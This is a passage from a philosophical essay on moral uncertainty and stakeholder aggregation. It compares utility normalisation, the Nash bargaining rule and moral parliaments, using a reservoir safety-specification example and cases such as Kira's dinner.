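| Variance (as standard deviation) | 4.16 | 0.44 | 9.5 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2.68 | 0.43 | 6.3 |
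| Mean absolute difference | 5.12 | 0.62 | 8.3 |

The last column shows the exchange rate k from earlier. Before D was added, k was 1 under every method. It is now well above 7/3, the point at which C overtakes B, under every method, because D is so bad for the operators that the differences between A, B and C become small relative to their whole scale.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with moral theories. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only humans have moral status or all sentient creatures do. He has three serious applications: cash transfers to poor communities, a leafleting campaign for veganism, and an attempt to eradicate a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. A fourth applicant wants to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals, which both views rank last or tied for last. If Abdullah gives the two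 views equal credence, then on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's figures, both range and variance normalisation choose the eradication scheme from the first three applications. Adding the rat study makes both methods switch to cash transfers, although it obviously should not affect Abdullah's decision.

An option like the rat study is a nuisance for an undecided person. Among stakeholders, someone may propose such an option as a tactic, which a moral theory cannot do. The residents gain when D is among the options, so they have a reason to propose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not discuss this possibility.

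Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalising over only the options on the Pareto frontier. This excludes D, so both sides' spreads are equal again and B wins. I think any designer who normalises utilities should do at least this much, but the fix has limits.

Restricting the comparison to the frontier removes dominated options, but an option can be nearly as useless without being dominated. Suppose E gives the operators −9 and the residents 1.01. E is then slightly better for the residents than any other option, so it stays on the frontier. Range normalisation then gives B about 0.83 and C about 0.95, so C wins again. The frontier also depends on whose preferences count. If a rival power company became a stakeholder and liked D best, D would no longer be dominated, and it would again reduce the operators' influence relative to the residents'.

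Broad methods avoid the original problem because they do not recompute the scale whenever a new proposal is added. But the set of all possible options presumably contains dominated ones too, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the verdict should not depend on those either. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and does not let one party decide will sometimes let irrelevant alternatives affect the result. Bargaining rules can be affected too, since an option like D can change the fallback from which the parties measure their gains.

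### Are people easier to compare?

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that we often seem able to compare the strength of different people's preferences. For example, a family whose house is about to flood probably cares more about the water level than a neighbour on a hill who is worried about the view. People have similar bodies and needs and show distress in similar ways, whereas average and total utilitarianism have nothing like this in common. When stakeholders are individual people, a designer therefore probably has better evidence for comparing their preferences than an undecided person has for comparing moral theories.

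But many stakeholders are not individual human beings. The operators at the reservoir are a company, which has revenue and legal duties but no nervous system. Tracing the company's losses to the shareholders, workers and customers who bear them would replace one hard comparison with thousands of smaller ones. Some requirements also have little to do with anyone's welfare. A resident may object to flooding a valley because she thinks it wrong, and comparing her conviction with someone else's looks a lot like comparing two moral theories. Some theories are also easy to compare. Singer's and Kagan's views could share a scale at the flooded quarry because saving a giraffe had the same value in both. I think the contrast between people and theories is real but a matter of degree.

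A comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes putting theories on a common scale by setting the value of one dollar equal for all of them. The commenter admits that this could give strange results for theories that assign no value to money. Applied to stakeholders, the proposal would mean measuring utility by willingness to pay. The figures would be easy to collect, but a poor household that would give up a month's food for a higher flood wall would count for less than a rich one that would give up a holiday.

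Groups face a further difficulty because their members may disagree about the facts. A person who is undecided about ethics still has a single set of probabilities, whereas the operators and the residents may disagree about how likely a flood is. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord cite John Broome's result that when coherent people disagree about probabilities, the group's preferences cannot both be coherent and respect every unanimous preference. They conclude that anyone adding up people's utilities has to fix one set of probabilities in advance. In the designs that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the world model could supply these probabilities, but residents who distrust the model would then have part of the dispute decided against them before anyone's utilities were added up.

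### Does equal say suit stakeholders?

An old objection to giving moral theories equal say is that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. On this view, if one theory really implies that more is at stake, the calculation should reflect that. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories truly compare. They defend it mainly as a way to keep theories with enormous stakes from dominating the decision, and to provide a scale where no true comparison exists.

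The objection's premise fails for stakeholders, because people can be treated unfairly. Philosophers call someone a "utility monster" if their preferences are so intense that adding up everyone's preferences would give them nearly everything. A group might reasonably decide to give such a person no more influence than anyone else, even if the intensity is genuine. Equal say is also practical for a designer who cannot check how strongly anyone feels.

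But stakes often differ, and giving everyone equal say hides the difference. Suppose that good evidence put the gap between A and C at 10 units of welfare for the residents, who might lose their homes, and at 1 unit for the operators, who might lose some revenue. On that common scale, A is worth 1 in total, B is worth 7.7 and C is worth 10. Range normalisation treats both gaps as equal despite this evidence, and so picks B. Broad normalisation would help somewhat, because the residents could have most of their influence on flooding and little on matters they care less about. But it would still assume that everyone's stakes are equal over the whole run of decisions, which is false for people who are poor or ill and have more to lose in almost every decision.

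The principle probably transfers best to cases where nobody can say how the stakes compare, such as a clash between two groups' convictions. When the harms are easy to compare, as with flooded houses and lost revenue, normalising them discards the most useful information available. A designer would do better to add up the harms directly and argue openly about whether any group deserves extra weight.

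## The Nash bargaining rule applied to moral theories

A weighted sum requires a way to convert between the parties' scales of value, and each method of deriving one from their own figures has awkward results. Bargaining theory doesn't require this conversion. For example, an employer and a union can agree on a wage without first establishing which of them cares more about money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ask whether the same approach could resolve disagreements between moral theories, using a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

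### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can both gain by cooperating, but in more than one way. In his example, Bill and Jack swap goods without using money. Each good has a utility for each of them, and the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of the goods in it.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
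| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, so he gains 5. The product of the gains is 60, and no other swap or lottery over swaps has a higher product. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. The sum of the gains would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

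Multiplying the gains looks arbitrary at first, and Nash did not start from it. He started from conditions that a bargain between two rational, equally skilled and fully informed people ought to meet. Each person's gains count from the disagreement point, which is what the two of them get if they fail to cooperate. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, spells out four conditions:

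- **Pareto optimality.** The bargainers do not settle on one outcome if another is better for both.
- **Scale independence.** Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change which outcome they settle on.
- **Symmetry.** If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes drop out and the one they had settled on is still available, they still settle on it.

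Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions. The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains and rescales both people's utilities so that each gains exactly 1 from it, which puts it at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1), with most of the probability on (1, 1), would have a product above 1, but (1, 1) already has the largest product. So every available outcome fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If the whole square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). Removing the outcomes that are not available leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the last condition it is still the answer.

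Roth showed that the theorem still holds if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that both people gain something. Suppose they settled on a wasteful outcome that gave each of them half of what some other outcome offered. Now halve every gain in the problem. The wasteful outcome is still available, so by independence they should still choose it. But by scale independence, they should choose an outcome half as good. Since both people must gain something, these are different outcomes, so they cannot have settled on the wasteful one.

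Of Nash's conditions, economists dispute independence of irrelevant alternatives most. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, use a different set of four conditions and derive a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. The proportional solutions of Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, fix the ratio between the parties' gains, so they require comparing the parties' utilities, which Nash's rule does not.

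### Credences as exponents

Symmetry is the wrong condition for a person with 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another. Economists already had a version of the rule with unequal weights, which Anbarci and Sun trace to work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use that version, with credences as the weights. The person should choose the option X that maximises

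N(X) = (u₁(X) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(X) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(X) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ(X) is the choiceworthiness of option X on theory i, dᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point on that theory, and pᵢ is the person's credence in the theory. The rule excludes an option if uᵢ(X) is less than dᵢ for any theory. There is no real negotiation between moral theories that could fail, so someone has to stipulate the disagreement point, and the results below depend on it.

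Nash's conditions don't specify where the utilities come from, but the formula needs quantities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory ranks gambles in line with expected utility theory. They call this assumption a little awkward, because some theories don't rank gambles this way, but they don't know how to drop it. As it stands, the rule can't include a party that supplies a ranking but no quantities.

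The formula needs no exchange rate because rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change how the options rank. Suppose the operators report k·u + c instead of u. Their utility at the disagreement point becomes k·d + c, so the c cancels in the subtraction and their gain is k·(u − d). Raised to the power p, that is kᵖ·(u − d)ᵖ. The factor kᵖ is the same for every option, so every option's score changes by the same proportion.

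Suppose that in the reservoir example the disagreement point is (0, 0), the worst result for each side, and the weights are equal. Specification B then scores √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7. An even lottery between A and B scores √(0.85 × 0.35), or about 0.55, while A and C both score zero because each leaves one side with no gain. If the operators multiply their figures by 100, the scores become 7 for B, about 5.5 for the lottery, and zero for A and C. B still scores highest, whereas the weighted sum switched to A.

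B also wins under quite unequal weights. Let the operators' weight be p, and move one percentage point of probability from B to A. The operators' utility rises from 0.7 to 0.703, which is 3/7 of 1%. The residents' utility falls from 0.7 to 0.693, which is a full 1%. For small changes, the product goes up only if p times the operators' percentage gain exceeds 1 − p times the residents' percentage loss:

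p × 3/7 > 1 − p, which means p > 0.7

Further moves towards A are even less favourable, because the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a larger number. So the rule gives A no probability unless the operators' weight exceeds 0.7 and, by the same reasoning, gives C none unless the residents' weight exceeds 0.7. For any operators' weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the rule selects B with certainty, which is the result Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state for two moral theories.

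With the columns unchanged, the weighted sum picks B over the same range, but the two rules differ outside it. When the operators' weight p passes 0.7, the weighted sum picks A with certainty, which leaves the residents with nothing. The Nash rule gives A a probability of (p − 0.7)/0.3 and B the rest, so at p = 0.85 it selects an even lottery between them.

The rule is also unaffected by the options that distorted normalisation, as long as the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Nobody wanted specification D, and E, the nearly useless option that remained after the restriction to the Pareto frontier, leaves the operators far below zero. If the disagreement point were instead each side's worst result on the frontier, E would lower the operators' figure to −9. The gains would then be 9.7 and 0.7 from B and 9 and 1 from C, so C would win again.

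### The logarithmic form

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms does not change which option comes first. Maximising N(X) is therefore the same as maximising

p₁·log(u₁(X) − d₁) + p₂·log(u₂(X) − d₂) + … + pₙ·log(uₙ(X) − dₙ)

The Nash rule is MEC's formula with a logarithm around each theory's gain. A logarithm flattens out as the gain grows, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) places the rule in a family indexed by aversion to inequality. An index of zero gives the plain sum, and an index of one gives the Nash product. As the index grows without limit, the result depends only on whoever does worst.

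Each uᵢ already accounts for uncertainty about the facts, because it is an ordinary average over the ways the world might turn out. The Nash rule takes the logarithm of each uᵢ after this averaging, when it combines the theories. The rule is therefore neutral about factual risk and averse to moral risk, while MEC is neutral about both.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world and two theories with equal credence.

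| Act | Theory 1 (state 1, state 2) | Theory 2 (state 1, state 2) | Expected choiceworthiness on each theory | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 |
| b | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 and 1 | √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41 |

If the theories' units are comparable, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5 and MEC is indifferent. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash rule selects act a. (The 2019 draft gives the products as about 0.58 and 0.5, which do not follow from its formula, but the order is the same.)

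For a single person, this preference is hard to defend. Either act gives her an even chance of 2 or 1. The acts differ only in that the outcome of act a depends partly on the facts, while the outcome of act b depends only on which theory is true. Sophie, who could not tell whether her doubt about eating chicken was factual or moral, would again have to find out which it was before deciding what to eat.

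The same preference makes more sense among people, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not draw this inference. If two residents of a town take the place of the two theories, act b gives the first resident 2 and the second resident 1 whatever happens, while act a gives them equal prospects. The town could reasonably prefer act a because the prospects are equal, which has nothing to do with uncertainty about ethics.

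### Splitting a budget and tossing a coin

Aversion to moral risk seems most attractive in charitable giving. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed budget and cannot decide between a charity for people in poverty and one for animals. Many people in his position feel strongly drawn to giving some to each.

MEC rarely supports such a split. Kaczmarek and colleagues give a similar case. A donor, Jane, has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. Each 1% of her fortune moved from soup kitchens to deworming adds 4 units of good on the first theory and removes 4 on the second, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. Since this gain is the same for every 1%, she should give everything to deworming under MEC. MEC would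 support a split if the good done by each extra dollar fell at the right rate, but one donor's money is often too small a part of a charity's budget to have that effect.

The Nash rule does support a split. Suppose the disagreement point is the worst allocation on each theory, and Jane gives a fraction λ to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens. The gains are then proportional to λ and 1 − λ, and the rule maximises 0.6·log λ + 0.4·log(1 − λ). The maximum is at λ = 0.6, so she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, matching her credences.

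Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the Nash rule ranks this split equally with a gamble that sends Jane's entire fortune to deworming with a probability of 60% and to soup kitchens with a probability of 40%. Each theory's expected choiceworthiness is the same under both options, so the Nash product is too. But hardly anyone who wants to split a budget would be equally happy with the gamble. They conclude that MEC probably treats the case better. Either the good done by each charity does not rise linearly with spending, in which case MEC can also recommend a split, or splitting is no better than picking one charity, however natural it feels.

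They consider the defence that if thousands of donors each spun the wheel, about 60% of the money would go to deworming, much as if each had split their donation. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that it is better to first work out what one person should do. The defence may be stronger for an AI developer who installs the same system at 100 reservoirs, since that developer decides for all of them. But the developer could also assign specification A to 50 reservoirs and C to the other 50 without randomizing, and the residents below the first 50 would want to know why their reservoirs were assigned A.

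Lotteries are more troubling when the options can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man, George, into its path. The decision-maker has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in a theory that forbids it. When two theories rank two options in opposite orders and the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, the Nash rule always selects a lottery that matches the credences. George therefore has a 10% chance of being killed by someone who is 90% sure that killing him is wrong. Newberry and Ord object to letting a random process settle such a question. Kaczmarek and colleagues' own version of bargaining produces the same lottery, which one of the three finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

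The proposed repair is to run the bargaining as before, then perform the act with the highest probability in the resulting lottery, which keeps George safe. But when two theories disagree about two options, that act is always the one the more credible theory favours. In those cases, the repair amounts to My Favourite Theory and likewise ignores the stakes.

### The Independence axiom

These cases reflect a conflict with independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. Suppose only A and C are available at the reservoir. With equal weights and a disagreement point of (0, 0), both have a Nash product of zero, so they are equally good. Mixing each half and half with A gives A itself and a coin toss between A and C. Independence requires these to be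 equally good too, but the coin toss has a Nash product of 0.5.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from MEC must break one of the axioms somewhere. Peitler does treat it as an objection in *Rational Bargaining* (2024), using the example of an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Under the Nash rule, she should toss a coin, but under the axioms, as in Harsanyi's theorem, no lottery ranks above the better of its outcomes. An arbitrator who prefers the coin toss to either award is, in this sense, irrational.

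Peitler's alternative is to set each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best available outcome, then add the results. This is range normalisation measured from the disagreement point, and it ranks A, C and the coin toss equally. However, Peitler shows that a rule which never strictly benefits from randomising, and which meets the other standard conditions, cannot fully satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anyone who refuses to compare utilities directly must therefore accept either a rule that sometimes strictly benefits from randomising or one that does not fully satisfy independence. Peitler's rule has the second defect. If the reservoir's designers added an option worth 3 to the operators and nothing to the residents, B's score would fall from 1.4 to about 0.93, while C's would stay at 1. C would then beat B, although neither option had changed.

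Peitler suggests three reasons why tossing a coin seems right. People may care about how a decision was reached, so that losing a public toss hurts less than being passed over. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these reasons aside, Peitler asks the reader to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and argues that little of the coin's appeal remains. The American Arbitration Association, whose practice Peitler cites, reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

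The argument is convincing for moral theories, since they have no feelings about procedure and cannot suspect the arbitrator of bias. Stakeholders do have such feelings and suspicions, so the reasons Peitler sets aside are often good reasons for a group to toss a coin in public. They do not justify the Nash rule, however, because it scores a secret toss the same as a public one unless the parties' utilities already reflect how they feel about the procedure.

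### An open verdict

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have changed their overall assessment. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively found the Nash rule inferior to at least one version of MEC, the kind that normalises each theory's figures by their spread, because the Nash rule is averse to moral risk and sensitive to whether a person treats her decisions separately or together. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better, though the abstract on a page at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute still states a tentative preference for MEC.

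Both objections are still in the published version, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, who quote its conclusion that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior". The judgement of how much the objections count seems to have changed. That conclusion is reasonable. When theories can be compared, a weighted sum uses information that the Nash rule ignores. When they can't, the sum depends on a list of options and a measure of spread, and the Nash rule depends on a disagreement point. Someone has to choose these inputs, and the arguments for any particular choice are not strong.

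### From theories to stakeholders

Moore and colleagues tested how much the Nash rule's compromises appeal to people. They asked participants to imagine a local health department choosing between three proposals that affect three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When the sum and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the Nash rule's choice.

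Earlier philosophical arguments mostly relied on a few hand-picked cases, but Moore and colleagues generated theirs systematically. When every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, the rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. When outcomes could fall anywhere between 1 and 101, they disagreed about 17% of the time. The study is decent evidence that people like the compromises, but weaker evidence for the rule itself, because anyone who simply likes equal shares would make the same choice in the scenario above. The proposals also had definite outcomes measured in the same units for everyone, so the results don't show what people think of the rule's use of lotteries or its insensitivity to scale.

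The Nash rule's result doesn't depend on the scale of each party's figures, which is useful to a designer who can't check how strongly anyone feels. Operators who multiply all their figures by 100 gain nothing, but they can still gain by exaggerating how much worse B is for them than A, because that changes the ratios between their figures. Neither the Nash rule nor range normalisation gives the residents extra weight, even if there is good evidence that they have ten times as much at stake.

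Stakeholders can also pay one another, which is usually impossible for moral theories. Nash showed that bargainers who can exchange money, and value it at a constant rate, should choose the option with the largest total gain and divide that gain equally. Suppose, relative to no agreement, specification A is worth $9 million to the operators and $1 million to the residents, and B is worth $4 million to each. Without payments, the Nash rule selects B because its product of gains is larger. With payments, the two sides adopt A and the operators pay the residents $4 million, so each side gains $5 million. Whether residents should be able to sell part of their flood protection is a separate question, especially if they are poor enough to need the money.

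The rule's use of lotteries is the part that transfers least well to moral theories. Nash noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. If A and C are the only specifications available and the two sides have equal weight, a coin toss gives each side the same prospects, and the losers can't complain that anyone favoured the winners. This may well be a fair way to share out luck between people.

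But suppose A allows a 2% chance of a serious flood each year and C allows 0.1%. Before the toss, the yearly chance is 1.05%, the average of the two. If the residents had insisted on a limit of 1.5%, a verifier that treated the toss as part of the system could correctly certify that the system met the limit. But the coin would have an even chance of landing on A, and the yearly flood risk would then be 2% for as long as A stayed in force. People want a safety specification to protect them from the system that is running, so each specification in the lottery has to meet the limit separately. A coin toss between two charities doesn't raise this problem, because neither option is dangerous. The requirement that each specification meet the limit is an inference, since none of the works on bargaining among moral theories discusses specifications.

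A designer who bans lotteries gives each side something close to a veto over its worst option and prevents a large weight from having a large effect. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), A leaves the residents with no gain, so its Nash product is zero however small their weight is. Without lotteries, the rule would therefore select B even if the operators had 99% of the weight. With lotteries, it would select A with a probability of about 97%.

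Writing more specifications is often a better remedy. Flood margins come in degrees, unlike the options in George's case, so the designers can look for a compromise like B, with a margin between those of A and C that both sides prefer to tossing a coin. If serious floods become much more likely only when the reservoir is nearly full, keeping it slightly lower could remove most of the danger while losing little power.

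## Moral parliaments: delegates who negotiate and vote

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person acts on their decision. The Nash rule, by contrast, gives the result of a bargain without any negotiation.

Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) called it a metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most questions, but the utilitarian delegates can trade their influence on those questions for concessions on the few they care about most. The person might therefore donate part of their income to research on risks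 to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Newberry and Ord gave the full account twelve years later, in the report that introduced Kira and her dinner.

### How the delegates decide

If a person's credences are whole percentages, they can imagine 100 delegates, one for each percentage point. Before a vote, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option.

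Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with 30 of the 100 votes has a 30% chance. This resembles Random Dictator, a procedure that draws one voter at random and follows that voter's wishes. But here the delegates bargain first, so the winning ballot may well be for a compromise.

The reservoir example shows why the method encourages compromise. Suppose the operators have 60 delegates and the residents have 40. If the option with the most votes won, the operators could pass specification A and ignore the residents. Under proportional chances voting, without a deal, A has a 60% chance of winning and C has a 40% chance, which is worth an expected 0.6 to the operators and 0.4 to the residents. Specification B is worth 0.7 to each, so both sides gain if everyone votes for B.

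Even a small minority has votes to trade. If the split is 80 to 20, the lottery without a deal is worth 0.8 to the operators, so they will no longer agree to B outright. But 20 of their delegates could switch from A to B if the residents' 20 switched from C to B. A would then have 60 votes and B would have 40, making the lottery worth 0.88 to the operators and 0.28 to the residents, which is better for both than no deal.

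### The hidden rule

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone opposes. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe an AI agent that is able to shut down the internet forever and has 0.1% credence in a theory hostile to all technology. If the agent draws lots at every decision, it will almost certainly shut down the internet eventually. At a 0.1% chance each time, the probability passes 63% after 1,000 decisions. The other delegates could offer concessions to stop anyone voting for the shutdown, but that would reward a theory for having terrible preferences.

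Bostrom and Ord's solution is to deceive the delegates. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. The majority therefore still has a reason to bargain, and the person never has to act on an unlucky draw. Newberry and Ord point out that real delegates would discover the deception, at least over time, but imaginary delegates believe whatever the person stipulates.

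The device has a drawback in the 80 to 20 case. After the swap, A wins with 60 votes, so the residents get nothing from their deal. Under a different deal, in which 40 delegates voted for A and 60 for B, B would win. The expected lottery would then be worth 0.82 to the operators and 0.42 to the residents, which is still better for both than no deal. Both sides gain from any split that gives A between 34 and 71 votes. The verdict depends on which split in that range they agree on, and the parliament has no rule for choosing one.

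Delegates have nothing to trade when they face a single decision between two options. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong post that invited readers to formalise the idea, points out that the more probable theory then wins however little it has at stake, just as under My Favourite Theory. Commenters suggested making the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise. They also suggested adding dummy motions that nobody intends to carry out, so that the delegates always have something to trade, though one of them called these motions "quite ugly".

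### Kira's dinner in parliament

Kira's parliament has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. If they all vote for their own favourite, the pie gets 40 votes, linguine gets 30 and curry gets 10. The No Pork delegates can vote for either linguine or curry.

Newberry and Ord argue that 60 of the delegates would strongly oppose the pie, that only the Animal Welfare delegates would strongly oppose the linguine, and that nobody would strongly oppose the curry. The Animal Welfare delegates would try to talk others out of the linguine, and everyone except the Human Welfare delegates would try to talk others out of the pie. Newberry and Ord conclude that the curry is the most plausible result.

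Only the numbers of delegates are calculated. The strength of each group's objections and the claim that the negotiations end with curry are judgements. Another negotiation is at least as easy to imagine. The Human Welfare delegates rank curry last, so they have no reason to vote for it when dinner is the only item on the agenda. But they could make a deal with the No Pork delegates, who are indifferent between linguine and curry. Suppose the No Pork delegates start out voting for curry, and that linguine is worth 0.6 to Human Welfare on a scale where the pie is worth 1 and the curry 0. If 20 Human Welfare delegates switch from pie to linguine in return for the 20 No Pork votes, linguine has 70 votes. The lottery's expected value for Human Welfare rises from 0.58 to 0.62, and the chance of pork falls from 40% to 20%. The Animal Welfare delegates would object, but they have little to offer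 because they have only 10 votes and were never going to vote for pork. The values and the deal are invented, but the parliament's rules allow them.

### Does MEC miss compromises?

Newberry and Ord's main argument against MEC is that it rarely selects a compromise. They imagine two theories and two options, where each option is highly choiceworthy under one theory and barely acceptable under the other. Many people feel that a third option that is fairly good under both theories would be better than either.

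The argument can be shown on a graph with one theory's choiceworthiness on each axis. The two extreme options are at opposite ends, like A and C at the reservoir. Under MEC, options that tie lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and on the exchange rate between the theories. MEC chooses the first option that such a line touches as it slides from the far top right towards the origin. If a compromise is below the straight line that joins the two extremes, the sliding line reaches one of the extremes first, whatever its slope. If the compromise is just above the joining line, the sliding line reaches it first only for a narrow range of slopes.

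For example, suppose B were worth only 0.55 to each side. With equal weights, MEC would select B only if one unit of the residents' utility equaled between about 0.82 and 1.22 units of the operators'. If B were worth 0.45 to each side, MEC would never select it.

The geometry is correct but supports the parliament less than it seems to. A coin toss between A and C gives each side 0.5, so delegates who care about expected choiceworthiness would reject an option that gives each side 0.45. The same is true for any number of delegates, because without a deal they face a lottery that always lies on the line joining A and C, and no option below that line can be better for both sides than the lottery. Newberry and Ord claim only that some versions of the parliament can select such options, and their preferred version would not, unless the delegates disliked risk.

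The two methods are also closer above the line than the argument suggests. When B is worth 0.55, both sides prefer a unanimous vote for B to no deal only if neither has more than 55% of the delegates. With the same figures and each side's scale running from 0 to 1, MEC selects B over exactly the same range. The parliament has an advantage outside that range, where delegates may still agree to move some of their votes to B, and it never needs an exchange rate.

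Moore and colleagues found that people prefer the Nash rule's choices, which gives some support to the intuition behind the argument. However, they asked participants which proposal was the "best compromise", and someone who is unsure about ethics may not be looking for a compromise.

### Other approaches as parliaments

Newberry and Ord also use the parliament as a general framework in which the familiar approaches differ only in their rules. One of these approaches is My Favourite Option, under which a person picks the option most likely to be permissible. This rule leads Kira to choose linguine. Unlike My Favourite Theory, it gives the same answer however finely utilitarianism is divided into versions, but it too ignores stakes, because it counts trivial and grave wrongs alike as impermissible.

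| Approach | Rules of the parliament | Kira's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party decides everything | Pie, with 40 delegates |
| My Favourite Option | Delegates approve every option their theory permits, and the most approvals win | Linguine, with 50 approvals against 40 for pie and 30 for curry |
| MEC | Delegates score every option, and the highest total wins | Probably curry, depending on the scores |

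The rules for My Favourite Option and MEC also forbid deals and tactical voting. Each way of normalising choiceworthiness corresponds to a different restriction on the scores delegates can give. For instance, range normalisation requires every delegate to give its worst option 0 and its best option 1.

Newberry and Ord say that how one counts theories doesn't affect a parliament's decisions, because delegates vote as individuals. This is true of their voting method but not of every method. In one that Ecoffet and Lehman consider, each theory gets a voting budget equal to its credence, and the strength of its vote is the square root of what it spends. If each theory spends its whole budget, one with 60% credence has a vote of about 0.77 and beats one with 40%, which has about 0.63. But if the second theory is split into two versions with 20% each, their combined vote is about 0.89 and they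 win.

### Majorities that go in circles

A parliament that decides by majority vote can produce cycles, as the narrow methods of normalisation can. Voting theory knows this problem as the Condorcet paradox. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally credible theories and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Worst | Second |
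| Y | Second | Best | Worst |
| Z | Worst | Second | Best |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each time by two theories to one. My Favourite Option has the same defect. Openly drawing lots would avoid a definite cycle, since X would have only a two-thirds chance of beating Y. The hidden plurality rule makes X certain to beat Y, and likewise for the other pairs, so the cycle returns.

Taking such decisions one at a time can also produce the dominated sequences of choices that Gustafsson objects to in normalisation. Putting more decisions to the parliament at once reduces the problem but makes the bargaining harder to work out. Newberry and Ord call the cycles a major theoretical defect. They also think some defect of this kind is almost inevitable in any method that avoids fanaticism (letting a theory with a tiny credence determine the choice because the stakes are enormous on that theory).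 They cite Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to uncertainty about the facts is reckless, too timid or intransitive.

### Attempts to make the parliament precise

Much of the procedure is still unspecified. Bostrom wanted to ban blackmail between delegates but had not fully defined it, and he had no rule for who sets the agenda. Newberry and Ord leave the agenda to common sense and concede that specifying the parliament completely may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

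The LessWrong contributors tried several approaches. The most productive was to replace the negotiation with the Nash bargaining rule, using the lottery that would result without a deal as the disagreement point. They tested it on a separate example, in which a parliament will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. Theory I prefers A and C, and cares twice as much about A as about C. Theory II prefers B and D, and cares twice as much about D as about B. The natural trade is A for Theory I and D for Theory II.

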